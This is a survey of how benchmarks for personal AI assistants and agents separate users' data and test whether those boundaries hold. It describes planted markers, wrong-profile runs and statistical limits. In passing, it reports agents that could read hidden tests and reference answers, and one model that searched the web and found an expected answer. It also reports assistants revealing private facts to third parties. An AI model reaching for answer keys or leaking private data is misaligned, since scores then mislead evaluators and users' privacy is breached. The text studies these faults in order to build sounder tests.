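APEX-Agents divides its data by project. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 480 tasks in 33 "worlds" from management consulting, investment banking and law. A task folder has about 166 files on average, so finding the right one should be easier than in Workspace-Bench. The benchmark covers many more settings, but it has only about 15 tasks per world, compared with 78 per workspace in Workspace-Bench and 194 per user in HippoCamp. An agent with a memory therefore has less opportunity to learn one set of files. Project folders are also unlikely to contain personal information such as someone's weekly health routine, so this design suits questions about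 work better than questions about a person.

Hua and colleagues left out 28 of the investment banking tasks because they had not set up the required connection to EDGAR, the US government's database of company filings. These tasks show that an evaluator can keep projects separate from one another and still choose to let the agent consult public sources, whereas HippoCamp bans outside information.

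### One set of conversations per question or user

LongMemEval tests the memory of chat assistants with 500 questions about past conversations. Zhang and Ma (2026) write in *MEMARENA* that LongMemEval joins independently generated conversations until the history reaches a chosen length. This lets evaluators precisely control how much irrelevant text surrounds the evidence, but the conversations may not fit together as one person's life.

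Zhang and Ma compared two versions of their own data that differed only in the names used in the conversations. In the first, each person had a single invented name throughout. In the second, people kept that name in the conversations containing the evidence but had different names everywhere else. A keyword search found about 15 percentage points more of the evidence among its top ten results in the second version. When the same colleague turns up in dozens of conversations, the right conversation is harder to pick out. Histories joined from unrelated conversations are therefore probably easier to search than a real person's, although the experiment didn't use LongMemEval.

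PersonaBench places its users in communities. Tan and colleagues started each community from three one-sentence descriptions of people, and GPT-4o wrote a fact sheet for every member before writing the documents containing hints about those facts. In under 1% of cases, a preference changed in a later conversation, making the older answer wrong.

The system under test gets the documents, with their dates and the names of the people involved. The team hides the fact sheets and chose not to release them, so the system can't simply read the user's favourite composer from the sheet. The team describes a system that searches the user's own documents but doesn't explain how it kept the 15 users' search indexes separate.

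Even a perfect boundary around a user's documents wouldn't keep out facts about other people. Of the 582 questions, 127 concern the user's relationships, including the one about a sister's favourite film. If the sister is also a test user, another user's documents contain a fact about her by design, so finding that fact in an answer isn't evidence of leakage.

The writing process also affects how hard the questions are. When half of the material was noise, the best search method found only 32.5% of the necessary evidence. Even when Tan and colleagues gave the models the right conversations, the best model recovered only about half of the correct answers. The models were old, such as GPT-4o mini, and some of the difficulty probably comes from how subtle GPT-4o made the hints.

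### One person in a shared world

Some assistants have to deal with other people's accounts as well as their owner's. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark for coding agents, simulates apps and the people who use them, and the agent carries out a user's requests. A simulation like this can include tasks that an isolated device can't, such as sending a payment and checking that it arrived in the other person's account.

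It also makes permissions more important. An agent splitting a restaurant bill needs to find the user's friend in the payment app, but it should not be able to read the friend's bank balance. Both are in the same world, so the apps have to allow access to one and block access to the other. According to Tan and colleagues, AppWorld is also limited because it concentrates on calling the apps' functions correctly, and the personal information its tasks require is brief and easy to obtain.

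MemArena divides a shared world by what each person witnessed. Its simulator runs 50 people through 15 days of meetings, messages and chats with their assistants. Each assistant's history contains the conversations its user took part in and the events its user could have known about. If Alice tells Bob about a medical appointment and later reschedules it in a chat with Charlie, Bob's assistant has only the old date.

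These histories overlap on purpose. Each person has about 401 of the world's 13,343 conversations, and the average conversation is in 1.5 people's histories. Zhang and Ma built a separate keyword index for each person. Their rule is to keep a question only if all its evidence is in that person's history. To see how much the division mattered, they shuffled which conversations each person had attended. The share of questions whose evidence was still in the right history fell from 96.3% to 4.8%. The 96.3% is a little puzzling, since the rule should have made it 100%.

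In a side experiment, Zhang and Ma tried four other search methods, one of which didn't follow the benchmark's isolation rule. That method, which favoured recent passages, searched everyone's conversations, including those from after the date of the question. Zhang and Ma disclose this in an appendix. None of the four methods, including the one with extra access, did well on questions that combine several conversations.

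MemArena also tests what an assistant tells other people, which HippoCamp leaves out. In 144 of the 1,523 questions, another person asks for a fact that the owner has treated as private, for friends only or public. The assistant knows who is asking and how close that person is to the owner. It should answer 71 of these questions and withhold the fact in the other 73. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates:

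- P, the share of forbidden requests where the assistant did not reveal the fact;
- U, the share of permitted requests where it gave the fact correctly.

An assistant that always refuses has a U of zero and so scores zero, and one that always shares the information also scores zero. When the evaluators gave the model Qwen3-8B exactly the right conversations, it answered every permitted request but withheld only 5.9% of the forbidden facts, for a score of about 11%. In one case, Ji had sent Malee a bank routing number, and the model repeated it to a third person who asked about Ji's finances.

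Assistants that had to search for the evidence revealed far less, at most 19% of the forbidden facts, but they almost never refused on privacy grounds. They mostly said they didn't know, or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, and they hardly ever gave the fact to people who were entitled to it. A benchmark that counted only leaks would have given them better scores because they searched poorly.

Zhang and Ma also put the correct decision, allow or deny, in the prompt, but the five models they tested still revealed 71–99% of the forbidden facts. These models were small enough to run locally, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may well do better.

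The simulated world contains only invented text, with no photographs or spreadsheets. Its messages are about three times as long as those in a collection of real chats, and 72% of them contain a question mark, compared with 18% of the real ones.

### Hiding the user's preferences from the agent

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) hides a user's preferences from the agent but gives them to a simulated user who answers the agent's questions. The tests run on an emulated Android phone with 23 apps. Each of four users (a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother) has a fact sheet of preferences, habits and constraints, and a log of past actions with times and places. The agent sees the log, while GPT-4o plays the user and sees the fact sheet.

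If the user says "order lunch for me today", the agent can look in the log for earlier orders or ask the user, but it can't open the fact sheet and read that the user avoids spicy food. HippoCamp's agents can't ask anyone, so they have to use the files to settle an unclear question, or guess.

KnowU-Bench has 192 tasks, of which 86 depend on personal preferences. In another 64, the agent gets no instruction and has to decide whether to act, ask permission or do nothing. The evaluators run these 64 tasks for all four users, because when a user arrives at the office, it may be right to order coffee for one and leave another alone. Each task starts from a fixed snapshot of the phone, and the software clears the earlier dialogue.

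Models that handled clear instructions well did about 30% worse on average on the personal tasks and those without instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 93.8% of the failures on personal tasks came from not clarifying what the user wanted or from satisfying only some of the preferences. These scores depend partly on how GPT-4o plays the user. It can make a task easier by volunteering a preference that a real person would have left unsaid, or cause the agent to fail by answering vaguely.

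### The same task for different people

In HippoCamp, each user has different files and questions. ChatGPT Agent Mode scored far higher on Adam's factual questions than on Bei's, but nobody can tell from those scores how it would have done if both had asked for the same thing.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) keeps the tasks fixed and changes the person asking. It takes 74 web tasks from two existing benchmarks and adds 44 simulated people in four groups: experts, older adults, young adults and practical users with a deadline. The agent receives each task five times, once in its original wording and once from a member of each group. The simulated person knows the original instruction and rewrites it in their own words. The agent sees only the conversation and can ask up to five questions.

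Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original wording to 44.1% with the rewritten requests. Completion was 50.4% for the experts and 40.2% for the older adults. In the runs that lost points, the agent most often acted on the request but made a mistake.

In 11.2% of those runs, however, the agent had stopped because the user told it to. In one, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before an offer went out, so the agent prepared the offer and waited. The user rated it 5 out of 5, but the automatic checker marked the run as a failure. A fixed task makes it possible to compare users, but the checker may then penalise an agent for doing what a particular user wanted.

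Li and colleagues also showed GPT-6 Astra the description of the user, but this wasn't enough to recover the lost points. Some of the difficulty of serving a person evidently remains even when the agent has the relevant facts about them, so a system with full access to a user's files can still give a poor answer.

PersonaCUABench contains no private files to isolate. Its information tasks run on live websites, so the agent has access to the open web. Carrying over state would be particularly risky in this design, because an agent that kept notes could meet the same task five times.

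### Boundaries within one person's life

Profile isolation gives an assistant everything about one user, but people often want boundaries within that material too. Someone who tells an assistant about dropping out of university may not want it brought up when they ask how to treat a sprained ankle.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines cross-domain leakage as a stored memory from one area of life, such as education, influencing an answer about another, such as health, when the memory is irrelevant to the question. Using a memory from another area is fine if it helps, as when an assistant remembers a nut allergy while planning a work dinner.

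Each of the 200 test cases has one question and 4 to 16 memories, all of which the model sees. A second model rates the influence of the irrelevant memories on the answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a failure. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%. The worst leaks were from memories about education and formative experiences into answers about health.

A model could avoid all such failures by ignoring its memories, so Pulipaka and colleagues added 100 cases where a good answer needs those memories. GPT-5.2 leaked least, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of relevant memories.

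The team's software searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then checked the most successful ones on other models, so the 53% figure does not estimate how often assistants do this in ordinary use. The cases are also much smaller than a HippoCamp profile, with about ten short statements each. However, they test something that HippoCamp does not. If an answer about Adam's court dates mentioned his health, every fact in it could come from the right profile, and the answer would satisfy the isolation rule.

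### New users and new worlds

Evaluators can also invent new people to keep a test separate from anything a model has seen before. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) does this much as Arya made the RECON case files. A program fixes the facts and answers, and a language model then writes the documents, which are chats and emails in Spencer's case. Each fact has a start and end date, and a checking step confirms that every planned fact appears in the text.

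The published collection has 14 users with short histories and six with nine-week histories. Spencer asked an assistant with no memory the same kinds of questions, a test close to a closed-book run. The assistant scored 15.2% on the short histories, compared with 89.5–96.8% for assistants with memory. Some of that 15.2% probably comes from questions where the right answer is that there is no evidence.

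Data from new people can still contain familiar patterns. Users of the same type in the nine-week set share an outline of facts about their work, so transfer is possible here too. The writing model can also add details that weren't in the program's plan. The checking step looks for missing facts but not added ones, and a later audit found at least one added detail.

Generated lives also let evaluators test systems at different points in a user's history. Spencer tested systems with questions at weeks three, six and nine, using only the history up to that point. At week three, a system that kept a summary of limited size beat one that stored facts in a network with no size limit, by 81.2% to 75.9%. By week nine, the network led by 90.4% to 78.4% because the summary had dropped older material. A benchmark of new users with short histories could therefore lead developers to choose the wrong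 system for an assistant that someone will use for years.

Zhang and Ma plan to go further by adding whole, separately generated worlds for evaluation to later versions of MemArena. The current version is public and meant for development. Generating its world took about 175,000 language model calls over 19 hours, which is little work compared with HippoCamp's interviews and reconstructed files. New worlds would also show whether a system's lead holds up among different people, since all the current results come from one group of 50. However, like Arya's case files, the worlds would share a style, such as the constant questions in the messages.

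### Choosing a design

The table covers the designs whose papers describe the division in enough detail to compare.

| Benchmark | What it separates | What the agent sees | What tasks share | Route it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoCamp | People's devices | One user's files | The user's files | Other users' files | Slow to build new users |
| Workspace-Bench | Jobs | One worker's files | The same starting files | Other workers' files and earlier file changes | Over 2,500 hours of annotation |
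| PersonaBench | Users' documents from their fact sheets | Conversations, assistant chats and purchases | Users and their communities | Reading the fact sheet | Difficulty depends on GPT-4o's hints |
| MemArena | Viewpoints | What one person witnessed | One world and many conversations | Conversations the person missed | Invented text from a single world |
| KnowU-Bench | Preferences from past behaviour | A log, the phone and the user's replies | Four users and one phone setup | Reading the preferences | Depends on a simulated user |
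| PersonaCUABench | The person asking from the task | The conversation and websites | The same 74 tasks | Reading the original instruction | The checker can penalise obedience |
| PersistBench | Areas of one life | All the stored memories | Nothing; each case has its own memories | None; it tests restraint | Cases chosen to cause failures |
| Spencer's users | New people from known ones | Chats and emails up to a set date | The generator and some work outlines | Knowing the user's facts from training | The writing model can add facts |

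HippoCamp tests whether a system can find and understand one person's files, so drawing the boundary around the device is sensible. Resetting the files, as Workspace-Bench does, would strengthen this design, especially for tasks that change files. An employer interested in finished reports would learn more from Workspace-Bench or APEX-Agents, where the output is a piece of work.

An assistant shared by a family or company needs a test like MemArena's, which scores permitted and forbidden requests together. KnowU-Bench is better for an assistant that can ask its user what they want, and PersonaCUABench is better for checking whether some groups of people get worse service. For an assistant that remembers its user for years, PersistBench tests whether it brings up the wrong memories, and Spencer's method can show whether it starts to lose older memories.

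## Testing whether the boundary holds

A paper can state that an agent sees only one set of files when the benchmark's software lets it see more. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) reports such a fault in its own first run.

### A benchmark that discarded its first results

DreamBench-SWE tests whether coding agents remember earlier work on the same project. Each task has three sessions. In the first two, the agent learns something it could not guess, such as an arbitrary code that a reviewer wants in exported files. In the third, it has to write software that uses that information, and hidden tests check the result.

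An audit of the first run found that agents could read files outside their task's folder. A second model, which maintained the agents' memory between sessions, also had too much access. The accessible files included the hidden tests and the reference solutions. Because an agent could have opened them, passing a test no longer proved that it had remembered anything, so Singh set those results aside.

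The problem had been hard to detect from the scores. One baseline, which stores earlier events word for word, passed about 73% of tasks before the repair. After the repair, it passed 59% in an early table and 73% in a later, fuller run.

Singh rebuilt the separation with containers. Each agent's container holds the folder for the current task and a read-only copy of the files it needs to log in to its model. If the software can't create the container, it records a failure instead of running the agent unprotected. Three acceptance tests then passed. Together they showed that:

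- the agent's container had no view of the host computer's user folders, the benchmark's code, the hidden tests, the reference solutions or the file of task sequences;
- neither the agent nor the memory model could reach a planted marker, a unique invented string placed where they should not be able to read it;
- both models still worked.

The last check matters because a container too broken to run anything would also keep the marker hidden.

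The agents' containers have an ordinary network connection so that the agents can call a model on OpenAI's servers. The only restriction on other uses of the connection is an instruction in the prompt, and Singh does not claim network isolation. The file protection could also fail later if someone attached an extra folder while debugging.

A benchmark can seal off the network even when the agent uses a hosted model. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software, has firewall rules that let the agent contact only local programs and the model's address. For web tasks, its software removes the network route and then tries to reach public addresses to confirm that they are unreachable. The Android version has no comparable check, and *RecreationWorld* does not claim hard isolation for it.

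Yang and colleagues report no such audit of HippoCamp. They loosely describe its containers as holding "benchmark data", so the file tests would be worth running there too.

### A marker in another user's files

To test the boundary between Adam and Bei, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Generate a random string, such as `KITE-7F3A9C20D16B`, and save it in Adam's profile as the code for his storage locker.
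2. Attach Adam's files and ask for the locker code. The system should find it, which confirms that it can read the marker at all.
3. Attach Bei's files, without clearing anything the benchmark doesn't normally clear, and ask again.
4. Search the answer, the retrieved passages, the output of every command and any saved notes for the string.

If the string appears in step 4, something from Adam's profile has crossed over, and where it appears helps locate the fault. A marker among the retrieved passages points to a shared index, and one in a command's output points to the container. If it appears only in the answer, the agent probably remembered it from step 2. Repeating the test with a second marker that the system has never seen would distinguish file access from memory.

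The string should be random. Twelve hexadecimal digits have about 281 trillion combinations, so a lucky guess would be too unlikely to matter. Singh's scanner, by contrast, raised false alarms over short strings such as "1-based", which also appeared in material the agents were allowed to read.

A marker can only detect leaks through routes that could carry it. A string in a text file won't reveal that two users' photographs share an index, so the evaluator should also put markers in images, recordings and calendar entries. Memory needs its own test. *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)*, a product description from the AI testing company LatticeFlow, describes separate checks for memory and files. In the memory check, the evaluator tells the agent a secret in one session and asks for it in the next, and another model judges the reply. In the file check, the agent saves a second string,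 and software searches for it in every tool result of the next session. In one of the company's examples, the agent passes the memory check and fails the file check.

The file check is more reliable than the memory check because it doesn't depend on what the agent reveals. An agent that retained the secret but didn't repeat it would pass the memory check.

A well-behaved agent may also never look where it shouldn't, so its runs may not show whether the boundary holds. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) uses checks that deliberately try to read answer files, climb out of the assigned folder, follow links to hidden material and open network connections. Every check of a scoring program had to pass before the experiment that used that program. For HippoCamp, a similar script could look for one marker in another user's files and a different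 one among the question records.

### A question with the wrong user's files

In a wrong-profile run, the evaluator asks a question about one user but attaches another user's files. If Bei's visa question comes with Adam's files, and Adam has no suitable photograph, the agent should report that it found nothing.

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing suitable found | The expected result |
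| Bei's correct photograph | Leakage, stored knowledge or a guess |
| One of Adam's photographs | The agent misjudged Adam's files |
| A file that neither user has | The agent invented it |

A correct answer is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove leakage. A model could conceivably guess that the right file is called `Id photo_1.jpeg`. Guessing is more likely to succeed on yes-or-no questions, where it is right about half the time.

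Many of HippoCamp's questions don't suit this test because their wording doesn't identify the user. When Bei's question about weekly health habits is asked with Adam's files attached, the agent should describe Adam's running. Someone has to check that the second profile lacks an answer. The evaluator should then compare the reply with Bei's reference answer, so that a sensible reply about Adam doesn't count as a leak.

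The order of the runs can help identify where a correct answer came from. Suppose the agent answers the visa question correctly with Bei's files and then again with Adam's. If the second correct answer disappears after a full reset, it probably came from carried-over state.

### A changed fact in the right user's files

The opposite test keeps the right files and changes the answer in them. For Victoria's question about Walmart, an evaluator could edit her files so that higher prices rather than more transactions explain the growth in one quarter. An agent that reports higher prices has followed the files. One that still reports more transactions may be relying on stored knowledge, an unedited copy or a leaked reference answer. If an agent notices the conflict and mentions both explanations, the evaluator should count that response separately, since a careful assistant might well answer that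 way.

The edit needs to be consistent and believable. Victoria's earnings calls and filings repeat the same facts, so changing one document would leave the original answer in another. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, while clumsy substitutions were recognizably implausible.

Evaluators should report a model's accuracy on the original files separately from how its answers respond when the files are changed, as *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) does for models trained to answer from documents. A model that ignored Victoria's files but knew Walmart's results could score perfectly on accuracy and zero on response to the change.

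Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested a related question on a larger scale. Their benchmark, AcquaBench, measures whether an agent's score follows an answer that becomes available during the run. It uses 135 questions about Wikipedia articles, each under three conditions:

- The agent gets the original documents.
- One document gains a sentence containing the correct answer.
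- The same document gains the same sentence with a false answer, taken from another question and matched as closely as possible for type and length.

For example, one question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. The model answered wrongly with the original documents. It answered correctly when a sentence naming Alain Robbe-Grillet was added, and gave a false name when the added sentence contained that name instead.

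The agents received the documents as search results, tool records, memory entries or reports from a helper agent. Across these four forms, each model made 540 attempts per condition. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model | Original documents | Correct answer added | False answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 70.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0 | 83.9 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 83.3 | 64.3 |

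The last two columns differ by 19.1 to 25.9 points, so the scores depended on the value supplied. The columns would be similar if the extra sentence had only drawn attention to a useful document. Part of the difference arises because false answers lowered scores by 7 to 8 points relative to the original documents. The four ways of reaching the documents all used the same underlying search, so their results are not four independent confirmations.

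In a harder version with 36 questions, the agent had to combine two documents to get the added answer. Scores still followed the correct value, by 11.8 and 14.6 points for the two models tested. However, an automatic detector that looked for a single document matching both question and answer failed. It ranked a success that depended on the added answer above an ordinary one more than 92% of the time in the simple version, but only 38% and 14% of the time in the harder one, below the 50% expected by chance. HippoCamp has 227 questions whose evidence sets contain more than one file, so searching its traces for a single suspicious file could miss a lot.

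Making correct answers available can also hide real differences between models. Qwen2.5-32B led a smaller model from the same family by 5.0 points with the original documents but trailed it by 0.6 points when correct answers were added, a gap too small to distinguish from a tie.

Luo and Peng inserted the answers themselves, so their results don't show how often agents find leaked answers. But their method would adapt well to profile isolation. An evaluator could put the correct answers to Bei's questions in Adam's files, then replace them with false ones. If the boundary holds, Bei's score should stay the same apart from normal variation between runs.

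### Comparing three scores

Comparing a closed-book run, a wrong-profile run and an ordinary run can suggest where correct answers come from. The table shows invented results for 100 questions about Bei that can't be answered from Adam's files.

| System | No files | Adam's files | Bei's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 4 | 24 | 60 |

All three would get the same published score of 60%. A simple reading divides it like this:

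known or guessed = score with no files

leaked = score with Adam's files − score with no files

from Bei's files = score with Bei's files − score with Adam's files

System A got 56 answers from Bei's files. System B knew or guessed 30 and got 30 from the files. System C knew or guessed 4, and got 20 through a leak and 36 from the files. The leak could involve Bei's files, the agent's old notes or the benchmark's answer records, and planted markers would help identify which.

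This reading can fail badly when a model knows many answers, because irrelevant text may stop it from using them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which models first answered questions correctly without any text. When a passage was added, even an unrelated one, they abandoned the correct answer in over 60% of cases. Suppose a fourth system knows 30 answers, Adam's files make it abandon 18 of them, and a leak supplies 18 others. It scores 30 both with no files and with Adam's, just like System B, so the comparison doesn't reveal the leak. A planted marker still would, because no model knows the marker beforehand.

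The subtraction can also understate how much the files contributed, since System B may have drawn all 60 correct answers from Bei's files. A changed-fact test would help show whether it did.

*APeB* (2026), a benchmark of personalised shopping, made a real comparison of this kind. Models received a search query and two products, one that the shopper had bought and one that the shopper had viewed but not bought, and had to pick the one bought. Guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct picks over 500 shopping sessions.

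| Model | The shopper's own history | Another shopper's history | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1 | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 68.5 | 69.1 |

Another shopper's history never helped, so there is no sign of leakage. The gains of 10 to 12 points from the right history are also unlikely to come from memorised links between queries and products, since those would be available in every column. The scores of around 70% without any history could still be partly due to memorisation.

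The drop in score when a system gets the wrong user's files is a poor measure of how much the right files help. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained a system to sort news articles into 15 categories using a user's earlier articles. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points when they replaced that history with a random user's. But a version trained without any history scored only 2.3 points below the original, so most of the drop came from the misleading history.

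Much of that material was misleading simply because it was about other topics. Using the history of a user with similar articles lowered performance by only 3.6 points. For users who were not in the training data, the difference between using their own history and a similar user's shrank to 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

This problem is hard to avoid in HippoCamp because Adam's legal files differ from Bei's student files in topic and format as well as in whose life they describe. Another student with similar courses and trips would provide a fairer comparison, but the benchmark has no such user. Wrong-profile runs can still detect leaks, although the fall in score does not measure how well the system understands Bei.

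### Changes that should make no difference

A negative control is a test in which a sound system should show no effect. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) uses several to check the author's own memory system. The system answers each of LongMemEval's 500 questions by selecting up to 16 past conversations and passing them to a language model.

Two of the controls checked whether the selection software was using information it shouldn't. In one, Chanhnourack shuffled the correct answers among the questions. In the other, the questions got new identification numbers. The selected conversations had to stay the same. A change after the shuffle would have meant that the software was using the answer key, and a change after the renumbering would have meant that it handled particular questions differently based on their numbers.

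The same idea would work for HippoCamp. An evaluator could shuffle the reference answers in the question records before a run, keep the originals elsewhere, and check whether an agent gives the shuffled answers, which would show that it is reading the records.

Another control tested a proposed step in which a model checked each draft answer and could revise it. The step corrected 3 of 12 wrong answers. Chanhnourack then ran it on 60 questions that the system already answered well, including 58 it had answered correctly in each of two earlier runs. The step revised 19 of those 58 answers and made 11 of them wrong. Under a rule fixed in advance, making even one correct answer wrong was enough to reject the step.

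Passing controls on one part of a system doesn't show that the other parts are isolated. In two runs with another set-up, where the answering model had tools, 28 of the 1,000 scored answers came from sessions in which the model had looked outside its prompt and workspace. In 13 of these, it only listed stored sessions while looking for its own prompt. In 11 it consulted the tool's memory, in three it searched or read other files, and in one it searched the web and found a page quoting the expected answer.

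Even the best-scoring set-up, with its built-in tools switched off, was less isolated than it seemed. Each request included about 60,000 characters of the operator's own instructions, memory index and other text. Chanhnourack searched this text for 248 of the benchmark's 500 answers and found none; the others were too short to be distinctive. The complete requests no longer exist, so nobody can check what else they contained. Evaluators who want to verify isolation afterwards should save every request in full.

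Running a test with the necessary information removed can also reveal faults in the questions. In DreamBench-SWE, agents without memory should have failed almost every task, but they passed 21 of 180 attempts. Eighteen of those passes came from two kinds of task that the agents passed every time, so Singh no longer treats those tasks as evidence about memory.

### How much a clean result rules out

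Suppose an evaluator runs 100 independent trials and finds no leaks. If the true rate of leakage is *p*, the chance of this result is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%

With 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out rates above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%. When there are many trials, 3 divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

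| Trials without a leak | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 581 | 0.5% |

In Chanhnourack's audit, a control test missed a drop in accuracy. A new setting for the answering model broke none of the 60 control answers, so it was tried in two full runs of 500 questions. Correct answers fell from 476 to 461 in one run and from 474 to 465 in the other. Chanhnourack estimates that the setting broke about 3.4% of correct answers. At that rate, a test of 60 answers would show no failures about 13% of the time.

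The calculation also assumes that the test detects every leak. If it detects only half of them, 100 clean trials are consistent with a true leak rate as high as about 6%.

Singh's three acceptance tests examined how the container was built. If a file isn't in the container, every attempt to open it will fail, so the tests are stronger evidence than three successes in random trials, which would rule out only failure rates above 63%. However, a later run might use a different configuration, so the software should repeat the tests whenever it builds a new container.

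For intermittent faults, the evaluator has to count only the trials in which the fault could occur. If a hosted agent sometimes keeps the previous user's files connected after a switch between users, asking 100 questions about Bei after one switch tests for that fault once. A single pass through HippoCamp's three users includes only two switches, so reaching the 3% limit would take repeated passes, with 100 switches in total and a check for a marker after each one.

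## What a score over three profiles can show

The difference between counting questions and counting users matters for accuracy scores as well as for leaks. HippoCamp has 581 questions about only three people.

Under profile isolation, every question about Bei depends on the same folders, friends and collection of videos. A system that can't interpret video will get many of the questions about her wrong, and one that reads legal documents well will get many of those about Adam right. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. Another hundred questions about Bei would give a better estimate of how well a system handles her files, but we would learn very little from them about how it would handle a fourth user's.

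### Three averages from the same answers

The table shows how the two best systems did on factual questions.

| | Bei | Adam | Victoria | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 215 | 103 | 203 | 521 |
| ChatGPT Agent Mode, correct | 67 (31.2%) | 93 (90.3%) | 136 (67.0%) | 296 (56.8%) |
| GPT-5.2 terminal agent, correct | 64 (29.8%) | 61 (59.2%) | 113 (55.7%) | 238 (45.7%) |
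| Lead in percentage points | 1.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.1 |

Yang and colleagues publish the percentages but not the number of questions per user, so the counts here are reconstructed. Every published factual accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of what a whole number of correct answers out of these totals would give. With 20 profiling questions added for each user, the counts also reproduce each user's average difficulty score. The records in the released dataset would show whether the counts are right.

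The paper has two different figures for ChatGPT Agent Mode's factual accuracy. The main results give 62.8%, the plain mean of the three users' scores:

(31.2 + 90.3 + 67.0) / 3 = 62.8

A later summary gives 56.8%, or 296 correct answers out of 521. This is lower than the earlier figure because Bei, the hardest user, has more than twice as many questions as Adam, the easiest.

The plain mean of the profile scores is better for a claim about users, because the number of questions about each person depends on what the annotators wrote and kept. The average over all questions describes performance on this particular set of questions.

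The leaderboard on Yang and colleagues' project page lists another figure for ChatGPT Agent Mode, 55.6%, which is the mean of its factual and profiling scores. This mean gives the 60 profiling questions as much weight as the 521 factual ones. It is close to the agent's accuracy over all 581 questions (55.9%), but the choice between the two measures matters more for other systems. The GPT-5.2 agent scores 39.1% on the leaderboard and 44.1% over all questions. The terminal agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash is fifth on the leaderboard but would be eighth of nine if ranked by accuracy over all questions.

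### Uncertainty about questions and about users

A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if evaluators repeated the test with a new sample. If the 521 factual questions were independent, the standard error of the 56.8% score would be:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.568 × 0.432 / 521) ≈ 2.2 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it would be 56.8% ± 4.3 points.

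To estimate average accuracy over a wider population of users, an evaluator has only three observations, one for each profile. Their standard deviation *s* is 29.8 points, and with *k* profiles the standard error of the plain mean is:

*s* / √*k* = 29.8 / √3 ≈ 17.2 points

Three scores also give a poor estimate of how much users vary, so the interval needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. The usual choice is 4.30, from the *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of profiles). The interval is then 62.8% ± 74 points, or −11% to 137%, which includes every possible accuracy from 0% to 100%.

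Profiling scores have a similar problem. ChatGPT Agent Mode was asked 20 profiling questions about each of the three users and answered 7, 11 and 11 correctly. Treating all 60 answers as independent gives an accuracy of 48.3% ± 13 percentage points, while treating the three users as the sample widens the margin to ± 29 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a method for this problem from the social sciences to language model evaluation. The clustered standard error allows for questions that come in related groups:

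SE = (1/*n*) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of (score − overall mean))²)

Overall accuracy on HippoCamp is 56.8%. Compared with what that rate would give for each user, Bei has 55.1 fewer correct answers, Adam has 34.5 more and Victoria has 20.7 more. Squaring these differences, adding them and taking the square root gives 68.2. Dividing by the number of questions, 521, gives a standard error of 13.1 points, six times what it would be if the questions were independent.

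If results within a cluster were unrelated, positive and negative differences would mostly cancel, and the formula would give roughly the ordinary standard error. If every question in a cluster had the same result, each cluster would count as a single observation.

Miller found smaller adjustments on two reading tests with many more clusters. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has 1,045 passages, it was 1.10 times the ordinary one. The method tends to underestimate uncertainty when there are few clusters, so even 13.1 points is probably too low for HippoCamp.

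### How much the questions overlap

Another way to describe the problem is to ask how many independent questions would be equally informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which deals with tests built from families of similar prompts, uses a standard formula:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the average number of questions per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between clusters. When clusters are large, even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the actual number.

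ChatGPT Agent Mode's factual scores imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.3 between results on questions about the same profile. HippoCamp has about 174 factual questions for each of its three profiles, so the effective number of independent questions is about 10. Writing more questions about the same profiles would barely increase this number, because it cannot exceed the number of profiles divided by ρ, or 3 / 0.3 = 10.

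The estimate of 0.3 is rough because three users may not cover the full range of users. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), which applies the same measure to repeated attempts at tasks, similarly warns that a small number of tasks may not cover the full range of difficulty.

Tasks that share an environment don't always produce similar results. *OpenGameEval* (2026) has 84 programming tasks built on 11 shared game worlds, and its intraclass correlation averaged zero across 13 models. Resampling whole worlds instead of individual tasks raised the standard errors by only 6% on average. A task's difficulty in this benchmark apparently depended much more on the task itself than on its world.

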